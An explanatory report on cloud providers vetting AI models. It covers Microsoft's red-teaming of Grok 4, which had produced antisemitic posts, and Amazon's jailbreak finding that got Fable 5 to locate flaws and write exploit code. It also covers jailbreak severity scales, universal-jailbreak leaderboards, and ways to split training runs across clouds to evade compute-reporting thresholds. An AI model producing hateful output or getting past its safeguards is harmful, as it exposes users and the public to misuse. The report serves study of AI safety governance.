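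The main account of Microsoft's reaction comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Verge. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reported on 7 August that the posts had caused alarm inside the company just as it was preparing to list Grok 4. Microsoft had spent July red-teaming the model, and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". By August, the company was working on a private preview for a handful of customers. It refused to give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson.

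Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its customers on 29 September. It stated in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) that it had worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design" and had put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. The announcement did not mention the antisemitic posts or any delay.

Microsoft was franker on its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), where it reported that the model was "less aligned" in its evaluations than the other models it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It also warned that Grok 4 may produce explicit content more readily than other models and that the filter may not cover every kind of harm.

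The card supports the main claim of Warren's sources, that Grok 4 did badly in Microsoft's tests. It does not confirm that the tests or the posts caused the delay, or show whether the results improved between July and September.

The September release was a preview. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on 27 February 2026 (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). The long wait was probably not a special precaution against Grok 4, because Microsoft says it was the first xAI model to become generally available, and even Grok 3, which Microsoft had listed quickly, was still not generally available.

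### What customers paid for the filtered model

Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens at launch, with the content filter included. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. xAI charged $3 and $15 when Willison recorded its prices in July. *Grok-4*, a page of price data for the chatbot service Poe, shows the same rates in mid-October, so they presumably applied in September too.

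Suppose a company sends Grok 4 10 million tokens of customer letters in a month, each letter well under 128,000 tokens, and gets back 2 million tokens of replies:

xAI: 10 × $3 + 2 × $15 = $60

Microsoft: 10 × $5.50 + 2 × $27.50 = $110

The company pays $50 more through Microsoft, a premium of 83%. The cost of safety can account for only part of this, because the price also covered hosting, support, a single bill for all Microsoft's cloud services and, presumably, a profit. Microsoft's price may also have averaged in xAI's higher rates for long requests. xAI charged $6 and $30 once a request passed 128,000 input tokens, slightly more than Microsoft's price. Microsoft's service may not have accepted requests that long. Its announcement gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, but its model card gives 256,000.

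Other prices also suggest that the filter explains little of the premium. Microsoft had sold Grok 3 for $3 and $15 in May. In August 2026 it charged $2 and $6 for Grok 4.6, according to Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, a copy of Microsoft's announcement. DataNorth's *xAI's Grok 4.6 reaches Amazon Bedrock* gives the same price for Amazon and xAI. So Microsoft's premium had disappeared, though it still filtered by default. However, Microsoft may bill separately for filtering in some cases, which would make the later price look lower than it was.

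### What the delay changed

Nothing public shows that xAI changed the model while Microsoft was testing it. The work on "responsible design" might have included retraining or been limited to the filters around the model. The documentation did improve. Grok 4 had no model card when xAI launched it in July, as Willison pointed out, but by September Microsoft could refer customers to one from xAI. Neither company has said whether Microsoft asked for the card.

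DeepSeek R1 had already come with default filtering in January, so it was not a new safeguard. Microsoft also lets customers easily disable the filter for some deployments with a switch on a settings page. Developers who want a model to produce hateful or explicit text are the most likely to use it.

The clearer additions were the warning on Microsoft's card and its advice that customers give Grok 4 safety instructions, use the filter, and run their own tests before relying on the model. Microsoft offers a tool for such tests, in which one AI model sends hostile prompts to the customer's application and another grades the answers by severity. The tool then reports a defect rate, the percentage of answers above a severity that the customer chooses. When Microsoft compared the automated grades with human ones, they matched well for sexual content and self-harm but less well for violence and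 hate, the kind of output that had caused the scandal in July.

Microsoft tightened its conditions for some later models. The table is based on Moneypenny's announcement and four more Microsoft model cards: *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, *grok-4.3* and *grok-4.6*.

| Model on Foundry | Microsoft's verdict, compared with other models it sells directly | Stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
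| Grok 4 | Less aligned | Filter on by default; Microsoft advises customers to use it and add safety instructions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Less safe | Same advice, plus a safety prompt that customers cannot disable |
| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 | Less safe | Microsoft requires customers to use the filter and add safety instructions |
| Grok 4.6 | None on the card | No specific safeguard on the card, which excludes attempts to bypass built-in ones |

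Microsoft turned its advice into a requirement for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, while admitting that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Customers have to implement these safeguards themselves, and Microsoft doesn't explain in the cards how it would detect a customer who didn't. The fixed safety prompt on Grok 4.1 Fast is harder to avoid because Microsoft adds it to the model's instructions, but a jailbreak might get the model to disregard it.

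The repeated verdicts suggest that publishing bad results did not push xAI to match its competitors. But the verdicts only compare Grok with other models, so Grok may have become safer while the others improved just as fast. The missing verdict for Grok 4.6 is hard to explain, since Grok 4.3 was also in preview when its card included one. Microsoft may have tested Grok 4.6 without publishing the results, or it may not have finished testing.

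### No known restriction in January 2026

No cloud company is known to have restricted Grok in January 2026, when Apple privately warned xAI about sexual images of real people. A cloud company might have given a similar warning in private, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available in February and mentioned no suspension. Amazon had no xAI models to suspend, since its catalogue included none until 15 June, according to AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

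Microsoft also had a reasonable defence. The version of Grok 4 in its catalogue accepts pictures but produces only text, so nobody could have used it to make the images. But the scandal was evidence of how xAI handled safeguards, and Microsoft had already warned its customers about explicit content.

xAI, by then also called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. Amazon announced it on 19 August and Google released it on 21 August. Microsoft followed on 26 August, the date that Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) gives for xAI's announcement. Microsoft was the slowest of the three, but it took only two weeks, compared with nearly twelve for Grok 4. Google made the model generally available at once, while Microsoft released it as a preview.

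### Does competition weaken admission conditions?

A cloud company that refuses a popular model may lose customers to one that accepts it. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that Oracle already offered Grok 4 when Microsoft opened it to everyone, and describes Microsoft as trying to build an "AI supermarket". Microsoft has claimed the widest selection of models of any cloud, and AWS presented xAI's arrival as "even more choice". If cloud companies have to offer every well-known model, safety tests can determine what warning a model carries but not whether customers can get it. Grok fits this argument because Microsoft repeatedly found xAI's models less safe than the others it sold directly and still listed them.

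One counterargument is that business customers want hosts to set conditions for admitting models. A bank would face a scandal if its chatbot praised Hitler, so it has good reason to prefer a host that tests and filters models. Microsoft (2026) says enterprises have been asking for a choice of models along with its cloud's controls. Warren reported that Microsoft wanted to be sure Grok 4 was ready for enterprise use before releasing it widely.

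Some customers bar models that the catalogue offers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handled data, including the lack of a European zone for processing it. This is one anonymous comment, but it illustrates a weakness in the reply. The bank could protect its own data by choosing a different model from the same catalogue, so it had no need to ask Microsoft to withhold Claude from everyone else.

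Customers have even less reason to demand that a cloud company keep an easily jailbroken model away from other people, since the victims of misuse may not be customers. Customer demand is therefore more likely to lead cloud companies to add filters, warnings and controls than to refuse to host a model. Microsoft's stricter terms for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 show that a cloud company can add conditions while its rivals sell the same developer's models, at least when the conditions don't stop anyone from buying.

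## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the shared jailbreak scale

Amazon's tests of Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, had much wider consequences than Microsoft's tests of Grok 4, which led to a warning for Microsoft's own customers. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon reportedly told the US government. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from users everywhere. The controls lasted 18 days. As they ended, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. An industry body published a similar scale for comment that November.

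### From release to suspension in four days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and added much stricter safeguards to Fable 5 before releasing it to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the details for 11 and 12 June, largely from unnamed sources, and Anthropic gives the other dates.

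| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about its finding |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
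| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

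The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

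### Was the finding serious?

On the day of the directive, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor. It said the flaws Fable had identified were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

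Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could produce the same demonstration.

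These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because someone else might have used it to get more out of Fable than Amazon did. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it ran the tests itself. Anthropic was also a little generous in calling the behaviour routine defensive work, since its own list of cybersecurity uses, published in July, includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should refuse.

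The administration blamed Anthropic's response more than the finding. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness". An Anthropic source told Axios that a national security threat was mentioned on the 1 p.m. call, but no details were given.

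The administration was probably worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, since an official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic was judging what the model had actually produced. A small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model deserves more attention than the same gap in a weak one, but this is a better reason for urgent tests than for a 90-minute deadline, given that other models would find the same flaws for anyone who asked.

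Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, whereas Axios' sources say that Amazon called the government.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had given the kind of help that defenders need from all AI models. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a fully independent reviewer. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted knowing few of the specifics.

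### Amazon as investor, host, competitor and tester

Amazon had several conflicting interests in Anthropic when Amazon's researchers tested Fable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Zuckerberg's Ringside Seat is Becoming A Big Problem for Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's customer, investor and supplier of computing power. Amazon also sells Claude through its model catalogue, Bedrock, and makes its own models.

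As an investor, Amazon stood to lose a great deal. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Suppose that Amazon owned 10% of Anthropic, an invented figure. A fall of just 1% in Anthropic's value would then cost Amazon:

$965 billion × 0.01 × 0.10 = $965 million

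Amazon's gain as a competitor was probably much smaller. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that the company is giving up most of its own models to concentrate on a single new one. Some of Anthropic's customers might have switched to OpenAI, but Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, so it could have earned money from those customers either way.

Amazon hosted Fable and lost sales during the suspension, but it also had reason to fear that a customer would plan a cyberattack with a model from its catalogue. Amazon is the largest cloud provider and has many public-sector customers, so such a scandal could cost it far more than a few weeks of sales. That fear seems a more likely motive than rivalry, and Amazon's researchers may simply have believed that they had found something dangerous. The other companies that called officials may have had different motives,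 and some could have been Anthropic's direct competitors.

Removing Fable from Bedrock would have had limited effect, because customers could have gone to Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. The government's directive cut off access through all three at once. In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistleblower rather than a bouncer, which made its finding far more consequential but left it no control over the penalty.

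It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. Security researchers usually give a developer the chance to fix a flaw before they tell others about it, but AI companies have less settled procedures for jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites the Fable case in arguing that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable.

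### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The classifiers also block some probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets past them may therefore reach only harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and says the jailbreaks reported so far have been of this minor kind. It is much more worried about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

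During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic claims the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well it would do against a new technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

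Other outside evidence supports the general claim that Fable's safeguards are strong. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 testing Fable without finding one.

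FAR.AI used only basic methods in its search and did not look for narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that withstands FAR.AI's attacks may still have one.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a small rate could affect many people. If programmers sent Fable a million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of them, it would block 5,000 more harmless requests a day. If ten people a day tried the technique in Amazon's report, the classifier would block about 500 harmless requests for every attempt it stopped.

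Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users still get an answer. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were right, someone who tries the technique now may get much the same result from Opus 4.8, and the new classifier has added little security in this case.

### How the draft scale works

Software companies rate security flaws with a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, although some organisations had their own scales. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, describes a score from 0 to 10 that rises with the number of companies and models a technique works on, the range of subjects it covers and the danger of the answers.

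In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (none) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A finding's level depends on its scores on four axes.

To see how the axes work, suppose a researcher gets a model to search hospital software for flaws when it should refuse. The model finds several kinds of flaw that other public models miss, but half of its reports are false alarms. The technique takes a skilled user many attempts, and the researcher tells only the developer about it.

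| Axis | Low score | High score | The invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Middling, because an expert has to weed out the false alarms |
| **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack | Middling, because it covers several kinds of flaw but only one task |
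| **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or the first or second try | Low |
| **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Zero |

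The scores add up to a provisional level, which would probably be low or medium here. If somebody posted the technique online, the discoverability score would rise to the maximum and the level could rise too, even though the model had not changed. If a free scanner could find the same flaws, the capability gain would be zero, so scoring would stop and the finding would be CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use.

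Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed one critical flaw in very widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the weakness soon. This rule makes it somewhat harder for a developer to play down a jailbreak of its own model, but the developer could still give low scores on the axes. Anthropic's draft names no independent body to do the scoring.

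Anthropic has specified a response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, it would begin putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed the severity. For less severe findings, it says only that the rating would help it decide how to respond. A shared rating might therefore not have settled the dispute in June, since the two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic should withdraw the model.

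### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing new.

By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government and then drafted a scale on which it would win that dispute. Techzine accuses the company of trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The conflict of interest is a good reason for other people to revise the scale and do the scoring, but it doesn't make the criterion wrong. Moussouris also defended Fable, arguing that it had done ordinary defensive work.

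A more serious problem is that one developer's weak safeguards could lower the ratings of jailbreaks on other developers' models. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. If Grok will help with an attack after a $58 search, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable adds little danger. A low rating may reflect that accurately, but it also gives each developer an excuse to leave a weakness unfixed as long as its competitors have it too.

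### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the main successor to Anthropic's draft. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware notes that the two are strongly similar and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the framework.

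The Forum's framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to use it. Together, the scores give a final rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain score.

Some of the definitions are more concrete than the descriptions in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. It gets the top score for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. The baseline includes what attackers can get on the black market and from models with fewer safeguards, so the problem with weak competitors remains. The Forum stresses that developers should still use their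 usual policies and security ratings to handle a jailbreak that scores zero.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, so its release does not amount to adoption.

It is also unclear whether Amazon had any part in the Forum's version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page records that Amazon joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists an Amazon Web Services director on the board. But in August 2026 the Forum's home page named only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page didn't explain Amazon's absence, and the list may have been incomplete.

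### Could a cloud company make it an admission condition?

The CA/Browser Forum's rules matter because browser makers reject certificate issuers that break them. A cloud company could try to enforce jailbreak ratings the same way, but requiring them now for admission to its platform would mean relying on a draft against its publisher's advice.

Even a finished scale would be awkward to use this way because it rates jailbreaks rather than models. A model may have dozens of bad ratings because its developer invites researchers to attack it, while a model nobody has tested has none. A cloud company could instead set a process standard that requires developers to fix any jailbreak above a certain level by a deadline, but this would still depend on somebody looking for jailbreaks.

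FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released with the July results, is closer to an admission test. It lists publicly documented attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand. A cloud company could run such attacks before listing a model, as Microsoft did with its own tests before listing Grok 4. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a common test is more informative than developers' usual practice of comparing a model with its predecessor. But Google would have a reason not to adopt this standard, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro.

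Amazon instead limits some powerful models to customers who meet certain conditions. Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI announced on 1 December that eligible customers would get access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber through Bedrock, for work such as finding exploitable flaws in their own software. OpenAI set aside up to $25 million to help companies in critical services pay for its security models. When a model is meant to find flaws, a cloud company has to worry more about who is using it than about whether a jailbreak could make it look for them.

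### How voluntary was the new standard?

No published rule required Anthropic to train the new classifier, but it could not sell its best public model without satisfying the officials who had stopped its sale. Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the government could lift the export controls. Anthropic then trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government, and the controls ended.

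Anthropic had more choice about the severity scale. Sacks had publicly demanded a fix, not a common standard, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want a standard. It had just lost a model for more than two weeks over a finding it considered trivial, and an agreed scale would help it argue that a similar finding was trivial in the future. Still, it announced the scale on the day the controls ended, along with promises to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove notes that an open conflict with the administration could also have hindered Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

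Amazon, Google and Microsoft faced no such order. Reuters cites a report in The Information that the administration was unlikely to place similar restrictions on other companies. But an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Techzine reports that OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 models, apparently alarmed by what had happened to Anthropic. A company about to release a powerful model had good reason to want a shared jailbreak scale before officials judged its safeguards.

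The industry might have produced a common scale without the suspension. 0DIN already had a score, and the Frontier Model Forum's members had agreed in March 2025 to share threat information. The suspension probably made the work more urgent and may have influenced what the scale covers. Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework both rate only cyber jailbreaks, the kind that had alarmed the government, although FAR.AI's tests also covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

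Anthropic does not want the arrangement to stay voluntary. It objected in June that the government had acted outside any transparent legal process, but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies the same rules to every developer of the most advanced models.

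## Cloud companies' checks on their customers

Amazon limits GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers, but cloud companies also rent out the chips developers use to train new models. In 2023 researchers proposed that these companies identify customers who rent enough chips to train a leading AI model, much as banks identify people who open accounts. The US government proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024 but is not known to have completed it, so the checks remain largely voluntary. The checks are also hard to do well because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses but normally can't see what the customer does with it.

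### Checks borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that no American law obliged cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most powerful chips, but they could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals, thinking that American cloud companies would lose business while China developed its own cloud services. They preferred know-your-customer checks on the heaviest users, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

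Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer may run before the checks apply. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.
2. The cloud company adds up each customer's use from the chip-hours it bills, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the company verifies who runs it and who owns at least 25% of it, and asks what the computing power is for.
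4. The company keeps records and reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs might include unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.
5. The government can order the company to pause or end a customer's access.

Banks have had problems with similar checks. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Checks against financial crime cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

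Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be much cheaper because only a handful of developers would reach the threshold. Orders that large usually go through a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay. But more developers would reach a fixed threshold as training requirements grow. Egan and Heim estimated that these requirements double every six to 12 months. At one doubling a year, a developer that uses an eighth of the threshold today would reach it in three years. The government could raise the threshold, but improved methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the scheme would also miss small, specialised models that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

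### Four roles for a cloud company

Heim and seven other researchers developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives companies that supply computing power four roles:

- **Securer.** The company protects its data centres and the models inside them from theft and attack. Ordinary precautions work against opportunists but probably not against hackers with a government behind them.
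- **Record keeper.** It stores basic information about who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an accident or a crime.
- **Verifier.** It actively checks who the customer is and whether the customer's claims are true, such as a claim to have trained several small models instead of one large one.
- **Enforcer.** It limits or ends the access of a customer who breaks the rules.

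The paper argues that the law should require much of this, but cloud companies don't have to wait for one. They already cut off customers who break their terms of service, and they could add safety requirements for AI developers to those terms.

Some cloud companies would make poor enforcers because they have a stake in the developers they would check. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggests outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. The paper also proposes applying the same duties to internal use, because a developer that uses its own data centre is not a cloud customer.

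### What the billing data shows

Cloud companies already collect most of the information they would need as record keepers. The table, based on *Governing Through the Cloud*, shows how much they could learn from this information as verifiers.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
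| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, data traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Cloud companies normally can't inspect it |

Billing data is hard to fake, but it gives only an upper limit on the computing a customer used to train any one model. A bill for 10,000 chips for a month looks the same whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones, ran a busy chatbot or left some of the chips idle.

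Technical readings can narrow this down. Chips that are training a large model tend to stay steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment, software trained on such readings identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. According to the paper, researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. A cloud company that classified 2,000 large jobs a year would get about 100 wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead it to report an innocent customer to the government.

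Neither billing data nor technical readings show what a model has learned or whether its developer tested it for safety. Confidential computing might help. It runs the customer's code in a sealed part of the chip, which could certify that the customer had carried out a particular safety test without revealing the model. But Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies sell confidential computing because it stops them from looking at customers' data. That would also make it harder for a cloud company to investigate a dishonest developer.

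### One training run, three clouds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, for a training run. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

Speed: 30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

Time: 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

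*Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of this size would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, which implies that each chip would do roughly half as many useful operations. At that slower rate, a developer would need more chips but could avoid the threshold in the same way.

Now suppose the developer divides the work equally among three clouds:

10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations for each cloud

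Each company sees a run that reaches only a third of the threshold, so none of them has to report it, even though the finished model is the same as if one cloud had trained it. The run would not trigger even the first warning that Egan and Heim suggested, at 50% of the threshold.

The developer could use the clouds one after another, with 30,000 chips at each for about 32 days, and copy the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see a customer computing fast enough to cross the threshold in 96 days, even though the customer left after about 32. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends recording a customer's computing speed as well as its total computation.

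If the developer instead rented 10,000 chips from each cloud at the same time, the speed at each would also be only a third as high. This would be harder to detect but harder to do, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The paper says that, with 2024 technology, they had to be in the same place.

The three clouds could catch either kind of split by comparing their customer lists, but American competition law may limit what rivals can share. Egan and Heim wanted the authorities to publish guidance, and were somewhat encouraged by an earlier official statement that companies could share information about cyber threats. They also suggested a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Comparing lists would not catch a developer who used a different shell company at each cloud, unless the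 clouds also knew who owned the shell companies.

### The rule the Commerce Department proposed

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make customer checks compulsory. Its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024), covered any American company that rents out basic computing services, including resellers. It was both broader and narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme, because it covered customers of every size but required identity verification only for foreign ones. The main terms were:

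- **Information.** Companies would collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses. They would not have to collect national identity numbers.
- **Verification.** They would verify foreign customers and their foreign owners by methods of their own choosing, and decide in advance what to do when verification failed.
- **AI training.** They would report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would define such models later.
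- **Resellers abroad.** These would have to run similar checks. An American company that learned that a reseller was failing to do so would have to end the relationship within 30 days.
- **Records and penalties.** Companies would keep records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and could face civil or criminal penalties for violations.

The department could also restrict accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for a whole country from which many people used American clouds for cyberattacks. A company with good security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

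The obvious way for a foreign customer to avoid the rule was to pretend to be American. A cloud company would have to decide who was foreign from information it had not yet verified, and the department asked whether that information would be good enough. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, but the upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

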